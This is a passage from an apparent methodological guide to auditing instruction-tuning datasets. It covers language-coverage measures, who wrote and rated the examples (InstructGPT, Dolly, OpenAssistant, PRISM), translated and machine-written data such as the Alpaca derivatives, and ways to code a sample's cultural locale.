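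Removing the multilingual releases is therefore a useful check. Occhini and colleagues did this for Hugging Face, tracking the models and datasets available for 6,003 languages from 2020 to 2025. The Gini coefficient was 0.910 for all resources and 0.966 for only those made for a single language.

They also conclude that the divide is widening exponentially, with English gaining up to 50,000 new models in a year and the languages at the bottom about four each. This and the audit's finding of little change can both be true, because a gap in absolute numbers widens even if every language grows at the same rate. If English goes from 1,000 models to 2,000 and Igbo from 10 to 20, the gap doubles but the Gini coefficient stays the same. An auditor should say whether a reported gap is absolute or relative.

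Filtering datasets by licence can also change the measured language coverage. In the 2023 audit, normalised entropy for languages was 0.52 among datasets licensed for commercial use, 0.45 among those restricted to non-commercial or academic use, and 0.16 among those with no stated licence. A company that may train only on commercially licensed data has a different mix of languages from a university that can use all the datasets, so the figures need recalculating after any filter.

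### From languages to speakers

None of these measures accounts for how many people speak a language. Joshi and colleagues' classification of 2,485 languages, which researchers still often use to decide which languages are "low-resource", at least presents the number of speakers alongside the amount of data. It sorts languages by the number of labelled datasets in two catalogues and the number of Wikipedia pages, a proxy for unlabelled text.

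| Class | Name | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Left-Behinds | Dahalo, Warlpiri | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | The Scraping-Bys | Bhojpuri, Cherokee | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | The Hopefuls | Zulu, Irish | 19 | 300 million |
| 3 | The Rising Stars | Indonesian, Cebuano | 28 | 1.1 billion |
| 4 | The Underdogs | Russian, Korean | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 5 | The Winners | English, Japanese | 7 | 2.5 billion |

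The seven languages in class 5 have a third of the speakers. Classes 0 and 1 contain 97 per cent of the languages and more than a quarter of the speakers, so some neglected languages have many speakers.

The classes date from before instruction tuning became common, and Wikipedia was never a perfect measure. Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, is in class 3 largely because a computer program wrote most of its Wikipedia articles. An auditor can use the classes to choose which languages to check first, but they don't reliably show what is available in 2026.

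More recently, Occhini and colleagues found that among languages with at least one model on Hugging Face, the number of speakers explains only about 30 per cent of the variation in the number of models (both on logarithmic scales). Their regression implies that a language with ten times as many speakers has about twice as many models. Breton, with about 200,000 speakers, has as many models as Igbo, with about 31 million. Institutions seem to explain much of the remaining variation, since nearly all the languages with the most models are official languages of states or international bodies. These figures need some interpretation. For example, Wu Chinese has only ten models for about 80 million speakers, but most of those people also read and write standard Chinese.

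A simpler comparison divides a language's share of the data by its share of speakers. According to a World Bank report, 19 per cent of people speak English, and English makes up 56 per cent of the open datasets on Hugging Face, a ratio of about 2.9. The Bank's 2026 report gives English 61.1 per cent, but this is not evidence of a rise. The original percentages added up to more than 100, presumably because a multilingual dataset counts under each of its languages, and the Bank rescaled them. The ten languages in its chart add up to 100 per cent, so 61.1 per cent appears to be English's share among those ten.

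An auditor will also want to know how well models serve the people who speak each language. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?*, published in August 2026, plots the number of speakers of each language against the number of web addresses with text in it. This shows where text is scarce relative to speakers, which helps predict where models may perform poorly, but despite the title, no models were tested.

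The Bank's *World Development Report* cites tests in which accuracy on language, mathematics and knowledge questions was about 45 percentage points lower in 16 African languages than in English and French. This gap is an average across several models, so the best model may have a much smaller one.

An auditor can use *The AI Language Proficiency Monitor* (Pomerenke, Nothnagel and Ostermann, 2025) to cover more languages and keep up with new models. It runs every day and tests models in up to 200 languages on translation, classification, general knowledge, mathematics and truthfulness. It rescales the results, averages them into one score per language and plots that score against the number of speakers. In the results published in July 2025, models scored highest in English. They also scored well in French, Spanish, Portuguese and German, despite these languages' comparatively few speakers,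 but poorly in Swahili, which has many.

The individual scores are rough. The published system asked each model only ten questions per task and language. A model that is right 70 per cent of the time would score between 50 and 90 per cent on ten questions about twelve times in thirteen. Google's translation software also produced many of the tests, including mathematics questions in 73 languages. Where the translation is bad, a model can lose marks on a question that makes no sense. The scores are good enough to rank languages broadly, but too imprecise to separate two languages that are a few points apart.

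Low AI use in a country is weak evidence about an instruction dataset's coverage, because language is only one of several obstacles. Misra, Zamir and colleagues (2025), in *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, found that in countries whose main languages have little data, the share of people using AI was about 20 per cent lower than their income and population would predict. That effect is modest compared with the overall divide between rich and poor countries. Mahler, Wang and Weber (2026), in *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence*, report that internet users in high-income countries visited ChatGPT nearly 50 times as often as those in low-income countries in May 2025, and they list connections, skills and computing power as obstacles alongside language.

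### Figures to report together

A dataset can score well on one measure and badly on another, so an audit should report several. It should calculate them on the data the developer used, after filtering and sampling.

| Figure | What to state with it |
|---|---|
| Names of all languages, English included | Code list; dialect or variety where known; whether programming languages count |
| Share of examples and of characters for each language | Whether the response or the request decides the language |
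| Number of languages above a minimum size | The minimum, in examples |
| Equally common languages, $e^H$ | The unit behind the shares |
| Gini coefficient or equitability | The fixed list of languages; the result without multilingual sources |
| Share of intended users with a language above the minimum | Source of speaker numbers; the same share with English left out |
| Model's score in each language | Date, number of questions and who translated them |

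The measure in the sixth row is the best replacement for the country score. For the country above, with a minimum of ten datasets, it would be 30 per cent with English counted and zero without it, which describes the position of the country's people far better than the score of 28.2. This measure requires care with speaker numbers, because some counts leave out second-language speakers. Joshi and colleagues give Swahili 18 million speakers, which is roughly the number of native speakers, but several times as many people use it as a second language.

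Any minimum number of examples for counting a language as covered is arbitrary, so it helps to report results for two, such as 100 and 10,000. If a language meets only the lower minimum, a fluent reader can read a good part of its examples, and an afternoon of reading will reveal faults that don't show up in any of these figures.

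## How to identify the people who wrote and rated the examples

A developer can stay at the same address and replace nearly everyone who judges its assistant's answers. OpenAI did this within two years. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early OpenAI project in which people compared summaries, describes its annotators as "more likely to be White and American". Two years later, half of the InstructGPT annotators who gave a nationality came from the Philippines, Bangladesh or India. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, set the countries of their own participants beside those in earlier projects:

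| Project | Developer's headquarters | United States (%) | United Kingdom (%) | Elsewhere (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summaries, 2020 | United States | 60 | 7 | 33 |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | United States | 17 | 0 | 83 |
| Anthropic's assistant, 2022 | United States | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepMind's Sparrow, 2022 | United Kingdom (owned by Google) | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| PRISM, 2024 | United Kingdom | 26 | 23 | 51 |

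The three American projects have little in common apart from being based in the United States. The table also mixes nationality with country of residence. Kirk and colleagues label the figures as countries of residence, but OpenAI asked its InstructGPT annotators for their nationality. A Bangladeshi contractor may live in Toronto, so an auditor should record both.

Descriptions of the people who wrote and rated the examples should include their first language as well as their country. According to *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), Sparrow's annotators all lived in the United Kingdom and had English as their first language, a group that excludes many UK residents.

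The recruitment channel can determine which countries participants come from before anyone chooses a sample. For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues used Prolific, a website where researchers hire participants, and looked for fluent English speakers who lived in the country of their birth. Prolific had 6,584 such people in Africa, all of them in South Africa. Pay also affects who accepts the work and how long they spend on it. PRISM paid £9 an hour, which buys more in Mexico City than in London.

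The other facts to collect are who wrote the guidelines, who settled disagreements, and who could reject work. The power to reject work is easy to overlook, but annotators who lose pay for certain answers soon stop giving them, even if no written rule forbids them.

### InstructGPT, Dolly and OpenAssistant

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data workers. Nineteen of them answered a voluntary survey. The nationality percentages fit 18 answers: four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans, and one person each from Albania, Brazil, Canada, Colombia, India, Uruguay and Zimbabwe. The nationalities of the other 22 or so are unknown, so the American share of all the contractors could be anywhere from 8 to 63 per cent. Ouyang and colleagues summarise the group as mostly from the United States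 or Southeast Asia, but this is true of the 18 only if Bangladesh counts as Southeast Asian, so it is safer to copy the table than the summary.

OpenAI also selected contractors for agreeing with its researchers. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers that the researchers had already judged, and they had to agree with the researchers roughly 75 per cent of the time to pass. A Bangladeshi who passed usually judged as OpenAI's researchers did, so her labels are weak evidence of what people in Bangladesh prefer. The screening may have mattered less than this suggests, though. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group without the test, and its members agreed with one another 77 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent in the screened group. The second group also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as strongly. But both groups came from the same two suppliers, and people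 recruited some other way might have disagreed more.

In 2023, employees of Databricks, an American data company, wrote Dolly, a set of more than 15,000 examples that the company lists as English. Search Engine Journal reported that Databricks encouraged them with a contest. In Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023), the chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, put the number of employees at close to 5,000, in 40 countries, which comes to about three examples each. These figures don't show how many employees were in each country, and nearly all of them could have worked in California. They also shared an employer, which probably narrowed their subjects and style more than the 40 countries widened them. Ghodsi acknowledged the sample bias and argued that the data could still suit the business uses planned for Dolly. His defence is fair for an assistant that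 summarises contracts, but it doesn't extend to personal writing such as condolences.

More than 13,500 volunteers wrote and ranked OpenAssistant's messages in 35 languages. The dataset's page lists 71,956 messages in English and 43,061 in Spanish, together 71 per cent of the total. Catalan has more than twice as many messages as Japanese, although Japanese has over ten times as many speakers. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) attributes the English share to the project's origin among English-speaking programmers, and the Spanish share, about a quarter of the dataset, to publicity from well-known figures in Spanish machine learning.

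Kilcher and colleagues report that, among 270 volunteers who answered a survey on the project's chat server, 89.1 per cent identified as male and the median age was 26. The respondents were about 2 per cent of all volunteers. A few very active contributors also produced much of the data, so even a perfect survey of the volunteers would not describe the people who wrote the average message. It is better to weight each person by the number of messages they have in the final dataset.

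OpenAssistant has unusually good documentation of who held authority. Its guidelines forbade text that broke the law of Germany, the United Kingdom, the United States or the contributor's own country, so a volunteer in Lima could not submit text that broke German law. Moderators could, at their discretion, delete a message or everything a person had written.

A voting rule settled disagreements about rankings. Suppose three volunteers rank three condolences. Two put the prayer first, the offer of dinner second and "Stay strong" last, while the third puts dinner ahead of the prayer. The software compares the answers in pairs and accepts the results with the largest majorities first, skipping any that contradict those already accepted. Everyone ranks "Stay strong" last, so the software first places the prayer and dinner above it, then uses the two-to-one vote to place the prayer above dinner.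 The merged ranking is prayer, dinner, "Stay strong", and it doesn't show that one volunteer preferred dinner. If most volunteers in a language come from one country, the merged rankings for the whole language will usually reflect that country's preferences.

### Did African annotators teach assistants to "delve"?

The best-known claim about annotators' influence concerns the word "delve", which became much more common in scientific writing after the release of ChatGPT. In April 2024 a Guardian newsletter suggested that outsourced workers in Africa were the source, because the word is more common in Nigerian business English than in British or American English.

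This explanation requires that African annotators wrote or rated many of the answers, that they used or favoured "delve" more than other annotators did, and that training passed the habit on. The evidence for their involvement is thin. Among the contractors for InstructGPT, ChatGPT's direct predecessor, who answered a survey that covered nationality, one was Zimbabwean and no others were African. That doesn't rule out Nigerians among the contractors who skipped the survey or those OpenAI hired later for ChatGPT. OpenAI certainly used workers in Kenya, but the work that Time magazine described in 2023 was labelling violent and sexual text to train a filter, which didn't produce prose for an assistant to imitate.

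The difference between varieties of English is the best support for the claim, but it only makes the explanation plausible. Nigerians may use a word more often than other English speakers, but that does not show that Nigerian annotators preferred answers containing it.

Training could easily have passed on such a habit, but this makes the African explanation less necessary. Preference optimisation usually includes a penalty, with strength $\beta$, for moving away from the model as it stood before. In theory, training to the limit changes the odds between two responses A and B to

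$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)} \, e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the probability before this stage, $\pi$ the probability after it, and $r$ the reward model's score. Suppose A and B differ only in that A contains "delve", and raters choose A 52 per cent of the time. By the formula that links scores to choices, A leads by 0.08 points. Ouyang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.02, so the odds of A rise by a factor of $e^4$, or about 55. Real training stops well short of this limit, and a reward model could miss so small a preference. Still, a slight liking for the word among raters of any nationality might be enough to produce heavy overuse.

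Several other explanations are therefore possible. Hurried raters anywhere may take a formal verb as a sign of careful writing. The base model may have learned the word from academic text and then overused it when developers trained it to sound informative. Newer assistants may have picked up the word from training on the output of older ones, in which case it is not evidence about the new developer's annotators.

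The African explanation is possible but so far unproven. An auditor could test it and the other explanations on a model whose developer has released a version from each stage of training. A jump in "delve" after supervised fine-tuning would suggest that the word came from the people or models that wrote the responses, and a jump after preference optimisation would suggest that it came from the raters. The auditor could also count other expressions that are common in Nigerian English and rare elsewhere, since a dialect's influence should show up in more than one word.

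### What PRISM found about place

PRISM was designed to record which people preferred which model answers. Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries and living in 38, and asked each about their background and values. Participants then chose subjects to discuss with language models. They were asked to have some conversations about something important to them, some about something controversial in their community, and some about anything at all. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", without guidelines on what made an answer good. Each rating is linked to a profile of the person who gave it, so anyone can recalculate the results for a chosen group.

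Kirk and colleagues ranked the models using all the ratings, then ranked them again for each region. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants from the United States than it did overall, a small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa.

These differences are suggestive but not reliable evidence about regions. PRISM had 60 participants born in Asia. Kirk and colleagues found that even random groups of 100 people produced noisy rankings, so a seven-place fall among 60 people could be largely chance. Of the 118 participants born in Africa, 91 were born in South Africa, and 47 of the 50 from the Middle East were born in Israel. People also asked about different things. For example, participants from the United States raised abortion more often than those from any other region. Because the ranking of models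 changed with the type of conversation, some of the apparent regional differences in taste may come from what people asked about.

PRISM is better evidence of disagreement within a country. Kirk and colleagues matched its American sample to the census by age, sex and ethnicity. When the most popular model in that sample was among the opening answers, it was the participant's first choice only 45 per cent of the time. The researchers also simulated letting 100 people choose one model for everybody. When all 100 were white, non-white Americans tended to get a model they liked less than when the 100 were representative. Even an audit concerned only with Americans therefore needs a more specific description than "American annotators".

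All PRISM participants had to be fluent in English, and nearly all the conversations were in English. A Chilean participant's ratings may therefore not match what she would prefer in Spanish, or what a Chilean who speaks no English would prefer.

### Recruitment and machine ratings since 2022

Public information about annotators has not kept up with the industry. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) argues that the people giving OpenAI feedback have become much more diverse, because users in 193 countries can now rate answers. But far fewer people rate answers than could, and the number of countries doesn't show how many ratings came from each or how much they affected training. Suppliers such as Surge AI, Mercor and Scale AI now recruit doctors, lawyers and programmers as well as general crowdworkers. Requiring an American medical licence would limit annotators to one country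 almost as strictly as requiring American nationality, so job advertisements are worth checking when a developer publishes no survey of its annotators.

Cost is one reason to replace raters with models. PRISM's participants earned about £15,000 for rating 68,371 answers, or roughly 22 pence per answer. No human rated the 250,000 pairs of responses in Olmo 3's preference data. At PRISM's rate, having people rate them would have cost about £110,000 in pay alone. Kirk and colleagues note that research with people is expensive and inconvenient, which makes simulated responses more attractive. The leading companies have not made public how far they have replaced human raters in their private data.

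Machine ratings also reflect assumptions about nationality. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo sort participants' descriptions of their own ethnicity into groups, and it classed people who had written "american" as white. Two of the researchers then checked the categories by hand. For machine ratings, as for machine-written text, the auditor should record the model, its developer and the exact instructions it received. The instructions matter because whoever wrote them did the job of a guideline author.

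Who wrote the responses may affect an assistant's values more than who or what rated them. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen base models and checked their positions on contested subjects throughout. Supervised fine-tuning on WildChat, a set of real conversations with OpenAI's models, raised a small Llama model's average probability of taking a neutral stance on immigration by 38 percentage points within the first tenth of training. When fine-tuned on Alpaca, the model barely became more neutral, but its support for immigration rose by 15 points.

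Preference optimisation usually changed these positions less, apparently because the chosen and rejected responses in common datasets express similar values. However, one method raised support for action on climate change by 27 points. Bhatia and colleagues also found that preference data could reshape a model's values when the two responses in each pair expressed clearly different values. An auditor with limited time should identify the writers first, then check whether the responses in the rated pairs differ clearly in values.

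### What nationality can show when the guidelines come from elsewhere

An annotator's nationality indicates what she could have contributed, such as a dialect or knowledge of local law and customs, but whether she had the chance depends on the task. InstructGPT's Bangladeshi contractors could have caught an error about school fees in Dhaka. However, over 96 per cent of the data was in English, and most prompts in the preference data came from OpenAI's customers, few of whom are likely to have asked about Dhaka.

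Guidelines can also change how the same people judge answers. OpenAI told InstructGPT's contractors to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A contractor could thus rank the same two answers in opposite orders even if her own views had not changed.

Some of an assistant's habits are easier to trace to the labeling instructions than to the labelers' culture. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that such hedging came partly from their instruction to reward answers that admit uncertainty. An auditor who hadn't seen the instructions might have attributed it to politeness among Filipino labelers.

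Guidelines from an American company don't always favour American assumptions. In its guidelines, OpenAI told annotators that "football" shouldn't mean American football and that "the president" need not be the US president. It also advised them to settle borderline cases by asking which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant, which leaves room for local ideas of good service. Annotators' nationality probably has the most influence in cases like these, where the guidelines leave the decision to them.

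An auditor who has the guidelines can measure how much room they leave. Raters from two countries judge the same pairs of answers, half of them with the guidelines and half without. The figures below are invented, for the choice between a prayer and an offer of dinner:

| Raters | Prefer the prayer, no guidelines (%) | Prefer the prayer, with guidelines (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Egyptian | 80 | 40 |
| American | 30 | 25 |
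| Difference | 50 | 15 |

Here the guidelines shrink the gap between the two groups from 50 points to 15, mostly by changing what the Egyptians choose. Hiring more Egyptians under the same guidelines would do little to bring the prayer back.

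## How to find translated, machine-written and culturally specific examples

Translating an example does not change what it is about. Alyafeai and colleagues found that the translated Alpaca examples behind CIDAR mentioned the United States and New York more often than any other places. Reviewers changed 5,871 of the 9,109 pairs, or 64.5 per cent, though some changes only corrected the Arabic, so this is not the share of examples with foreign content. After the review, the most common places were Yemen and Egypt. Both versions were in Arabic, so an audit that measured only language would have found no difference between them.

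### How Alpaca spread to 132 languages

Many instruction datasets descend from Alpaca. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) built *Alpaca* from 175 instructions and responses that people had written for an earlier project. They showed examples from this set to OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and prompted it to write more. This produced 52,000 pairs, about 300 for every human-written one, for less than $500. The process didn't require American content, but a word problem or a cover letter needs a name, a town and a currency, and a model writing in English will usually supply the ones most common in English text.

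Machine-written data can also contain mistakes about other countries. Taori and colleagues show their fine-tuned model naming Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, although Dodoma replaced it in 1974. The mistake may come from the base model rather than the dataset. If it were in the dataset, a grammatically correct Swahili translation would still repeat it, and Swahili readers are the most likely to notice.

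Alyafeai and colleagues list several translations of Alpaca. One Arabic version is uncorrected Google Translate output. A dataset called MITD includes a version of Alpaca in 132 languages, and its makers checked the translation by hand in only four. *Bactrian-X* (2023) covers 52 languages. Its makers used Google Translate to translate instructions from Alpaca and Dolly, then had GPT-3.5 Turbo, another OpenAI model, write a new response in each language. New responses avoid the stiff phrasing typical of translations, which linguists call translationese, but the translated instructions still determine what the responses are about. The dataset has 3.4 million pairs but only about 65,000 different instructions, because each one appears in all 52 languages, so a count of pairs would include a single request about Thanksgiving 52 times.

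### Fluent Spanish with an American setting

Take an invented example in Alpaca's style: "John drives 60 miles from Albany to his sister's house for Thanksgiving. His car does 30 miles to the gallon, and gas costs $4 a gallon. How much does he spend?" The response is $8. A faithful Spanish translation would be:

> John conduce 60 millas desde Albany hasta la casa de su hermana para Acción de Gracias. Su auto recorre 30 millas por galón y la gasolina cuesta 4 dólares el galón. ¿Cuánto gasta?

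A proofreader would find no errors in the grammar or the answer of 8 dollars, but John is still in New York State. Changing his name to Juan would make the example look more local without changing its setting. To set it in Mexico, a reviewer might have Juan leave Puebla for the Day of the Dead and drive 90 kilometres in a car that does 15 kilometres to the litre, with petrol at 24 pesos a litre. The answer is then 144 pesos, so the response has to change as well. CIDAR's reviewers changed more responses (4,879) than instructions (3,202).

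Tens of millions of Spanish speakers live in the United States, and the original's American setting would suit many of them. The setting becomes a fault when the developer claims to serve Mexico, or when most of the Spanish examples are like this one.

### How much of the data models write

In the 2023 audit, Longpre and colleagues found that models had generated 45.5 per cent of the datasets restricted to non-commercial or academic use, compared with 12.8 per cent of those open to commercial use and 13.6 per cent of those with no stated licence. Weighted by the number of datasets in each group, the overall share is about 21 per cent. The audit's own rules partly explain the difference between the groups. OpenAI's terms forbid using its models' output to develop competing models, so Longpre and colleagues classed datasets under those terms as non-commercial. These terms made up 12.3 per cent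 of all the licences they recorded, second only to one Creative Commons licence. Finding them attached to a dataset is good evidence that an OpenAI model wrote some of its text.

Synthetic text makes up a smaller share when measured by tokens, but that share has grown quickly. In their 2025 audit, Longpre and colleagues found less than a thousandth as much synthetic text as encyclopaedia text in 2020, and about a tenth as much in 2024. Encyclopaedias supplied a little over a trillion tokens, so models had written roughly 100 billion, or about 5 per cent of the total.

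OpenAI's models were the main source. ChatGPT generated 15.0 per cent of the synthetic datasets, GPT-4 14.4 per cent, GPT-3 8.3 per cent and GPT-3.5 Turbo 4.9 per cent, a total of 42.6 per cent. The true share with OpenAI text could be lower, if some datasets used more than one of these models, or higher, because the list includes only the five most common generators. The other model on the list is BART, an older Facebook model, with 10.1 per cent. The audit stops in 2024, before developers made much use of Chinese models such as those behind Olmo 3's data.

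The 5 per cent probably understates how much models influence cultural content. Longpre and colleagues found that synthetic datasets contain more open-ended and creative writing, and fewer classification tasks, than other datasets. Writing a short story requires choices about characters, place and how families behave, while sorting reviews into positive and negative requires few such choices.

### Japanese requests and Tajik textbooks

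*Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Ma, Mizuki and colleagues, 2025) began with about 454,000 English messages that people had sent to chatbots. Ma and colleagues translated the messages into Japanese with DeepL, software from a German company. Two open-weight models, which anyone can download, then each wrote a full set of responses: Meta's Llama 3.1 and Google's Gemma 2. The headquarters rule would class the resulting datasets as Japanese because Ma and colleagues work at Japanese institutions, but few Japanese people are likely to have written any of the text.

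The data worked well for teaching models to follow instructions. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned five base models on the Gemma version, and four of them scored higher on a Japanese conversation test than the assistants that the models' developers had built from the same base models. The researchers then compared Llama 3.1 with a version that had received further training on Japanese text before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning alone was enough for writing, role-play and science, but the clear gain in the category that includes Japanese history, finance and manners came from the further training. Ma and colleagues conclude that only such training can add fundamental knowledge of a language, but their experiment doesn't establish this because they did not try instructions and responses that Japanese people had written about Japan.

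In *Soro*, Liashkov, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and colleagues (2026) started from local material instead. Soro is a Tajik assistant intended mainly for schools in Tajikistan. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote its 40,000 instruction examples directly in Tajik from passages of Tajik school textbooks, Wikipedia, vocabulary references and information about Tajik history. So an American model wrote the sentences, but much of the subject matter was Tajik. The Ministry of Education and Science publishes the textbooks, so their history is presumably the government's version, which not every Tajik would accept.

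Native speakers checked a sample of several hundred examples for factual errors, unnatural Tajik, the wrong tone, and invented or foreign-sounding material, and corrected or removed the faulty ones. Liashkov and colleagues report a low defect rate but give no figure. If the sample was 400 examples and 2 per cent were faulty, reviewers would have corrected or removed eight, and nearly 800 faulty examples would remain among those nobody read. When a developer says that native speakers checked a dataset, it therefore helps to find out how much of it they read.

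An auditor can record each dataset's history in a table like this one:

| Dataset | Who wrote the instructions | Who wrote the responses | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | OpenAI model, from 175 human examples | The same model | None |
| *Bactrian-X* | Taken from Alpaca and Dolly | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Instructions only |
| CIDAR | Mostly taken from Alpaca | Mostly OpenAI model, with human revisions | Instructions and responses |
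| Japanese datasets, 2025 | Chatbot users | Llama 3.1 or Gemma 2 | Instructions only |
| Soro, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, from Tajik sources | The same model | None at this stage |

### Coding a sample by hand

Documentation often leaves out a translation step, but the text may show traces of it. Alyafeai and colleagues had to repair Arabic instructions that began with the noun "summary" instead of the verb "summarise". They also had to fix empty fields, long runs of English letters and exercises that made sense only in English. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Is It Good Data for Multilingual Instruction Tuning*, note that translation can ruin grammar exercises, for example by correcting the mistake the student was supposed to find. Such traces are good evidence of translation, but good software leaves few, so their absence is only weak evidence against it. A more direct check is to translate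 a sample back into English and search for matches with Alpaca's instructions.

To find out which countries the examples concern, someone has to read them. The auditor should draw a random sample from each language and each source separately, so that one large source doesn't crowd out the rest, and include an instruction only once if it appears in several languages. For a sample of $n$ examples, the 95 per cent margin of error around a share $p$ is about

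$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which is at most 5 percentage points for 400 examples. This is accurate enough to show whether American settings dominate, but not to measure rare content. If none of the 400 concerns Kenya, the true share could still be about 0.75 per cent, which would be 300 examples in a dataset of 40,000.

Coders should mark the evidence before they choose a country. For the Spanish example about John, the marks would be:

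| Type of evidence | In the example | Where it points |
|---|---|---|
| Names of people | John | English-speaking countries |
| Places | Albany | United States, most likely |
| Institutions and occasions | Acción de Gracias | United States or Canada |
| Units and currency | Miles, gallons, dollars | United States, most likely |
| Norms | Families gather for a holiday | No particular country |

No single mark is conclusive, since there is an Albany in Australia too, but together the marks leave little doubt. Norms are the hardest to code because a custom can seem universal to people who share it. It helps if coders write down the norm in a few words, such as "adult children live apart from their parents", and say where they would expect it to hold.

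Each example then receives a country, several countries or "no locale". Coders need the last option for requests that belong to no particular place, such as sorting a list of numbers. A good small example is Held and colleagues' classification of the 47 Wikipedia articles behind XQuAD, a reading test that translators produced from English questions and passages. Thirteen articles were mainly about North America (one covers Super Bowl 50), 11 about Europe, two about Asia, and one each about Africa, Australia, Latin America and the Middle East. The other 17, including the one on oxygen, had no particular location. North America's share is 28 per cent of all the articles, or 43 per cent of those with a location. An audit should give both figures, because a dataset full of arithmetic can have very few American examples overall even when they make up nearly all the examples with a location.

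The "no locale" group is likely to be large, because Sahu and colleagues found that typical post-training datasets have few languages and little cultural content. Two of the largest datasets they tagged are Dolci SFT, from the Olmo 3 project, and CulturaX, a collection of web text for training base models. Both cover more than 60 languages, but Dolci SFT contains much less cultural material.

Coding whole articles, as Held and colleagues did, is quick but can hide detail. An article on oxygen may devote a paragraph to the European chemists who discovered it, and a question about them is tied to a place even if the article as a whole is not. Some of their labels are also debatable. They placed the article on Islamism under the Middle East, though the movement has followers in many other regions.

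Two people should therefore code the sample independently. Ideally one comes from the place that the dataset is supposed to serve, since people tend not to notice their own country's defaults, and an American may read straight past the gallons. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for the matches that would occur by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of examples on which the coders agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how often each coder uses each label. Suppose that, of 100 examples, both coders find a locale in 20 and neither finds one in 65. Only the first coder finds a locale in another 5, and only the second in the remaining 10. They agree on 85 per cent. The first coder finds a locale in 25 per cent of examples and the second in 30 per cent, so $p_e = 0.25 \times 0.30 + 0.75 \times 0.70 = 0.60$, and kappa is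 $0.25/0.40$, or about 0.63. Raw agreement is higher than kappa mainly because most examples have no locale and are easy to agree on. The coders should reread the 15 disagreements before settling on a label. If the ten examples that only the second coder marked mostly contain American units and holidays, the first coder has missed the kind of cultural reference the audit is meant to find.

### Linking names to countries with software

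Software can look up the names in datasets that are too large for people to read. *Dataset Geography* (Faisal, Wang and Anastasopoulos, 2021) describes a program that finds the named people, places and organisations in a text, links each one to its entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts, and records the countries given there. For a person, these are the countries of birth, death and citizenship. For an organisation, they come from its location or headquarters. Einstein, for example, counts towards both Germany and the United States. The program ignores states that no longer exist, such as the kingdom of which Copernicus was a citizen, so he counts only towards Poland, which now contains the towns where he was born and died.

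In a set of English questions that people had typed into Google, 80 per cent of the names were linked to countries where English is widely spoken. In SQuAD, whose questions were written by crowdworkers, the figure was 63 per cent. India was the third most common country in the Google questions but seventh in SQuAD, so the source of the questions affects which English speakers a dataset reflects. Across four question-answering datasets, a country's total economic output explained roughly half of the variation in how often its names appeared, and its population explained between 27 and 40 per cent.

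For a set of Swahili texts, the share was only about 17 per cent, but this figure needs more caution. Faisal and colleagues suspect that Wikidata, like Wikipedia, covers the West better than other regions, so the program may recognise an American senator and miss a Tanzanian one. The linking software is also weaker in African languages. Versions with and without a separate step for finding names agreed on the best match less than 40 per cent of the time in the African languages, but more than 60 per cent in seven of nine other languages. The two versions still produced similar maps of countries, though two versions of the same software could make the same mistakes.

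The method also misses anything that isn't a named person, place or organisation. In the Spanish example it would probably find only Albany, because "John" alone identifies nobody and the program doesn't link miles, dollars or Thanksgiving to countries. If the example said "her town" instead of Albany, it would not appear on the map. Countries are also too coarse a unit for some groups. A Basque dataset that mentioned only Madrid and Paris would look well matched to its speakers, because they live in Spain and France.

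Names can also link an example to a country it isn't about. A physics exercise that mentions Einstein isn't about Germany. When Alyafeai and colleagues counted mentions of Arab countries in translated Alpaca, Sudan's count was unusually high because the Arabic for "peanut" is literally "Sudanese bean" and the data contained many recipes. The mapping is therefore best for comparing datasets or versions in the same language, where many of the errors will be similar. Running it on the hand-coded sample first will show how many examples it gets wrong.

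### When translated data is good enough

Chen and colleagues compared translated and locally written instruction data directly. The locally written examples were in Spanish, Russian and Chinese and came from the Aya dataset, which people wrote and edited (the larger Aya Collection also contains translations). For the translated data, the researchers put an equal number of Aya's English examples into each language, once with Google Translate and once with a Cohere model. They fine-tuned eight base models on each set. The results for one of them, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 1.5, are typical of the larger models on most of the tests:

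| Test | Locally written | Cohere translation | Google translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions written in Chinese (%) | 72.3 | 68.4 | 67.6 |
| XQuAD, exact answers (%) | 34.9 | 24.9 | 22.0 |
| Open-ended questions translated from English (score out of 250) | 187.5 | 137.2 | 132.7 |
| Exam questions translated from English (%) | 50.2 | 49.6 | 49.8 |
| School mathematics translated from English (%) | 40.9 | 38.1 | 40.8 |

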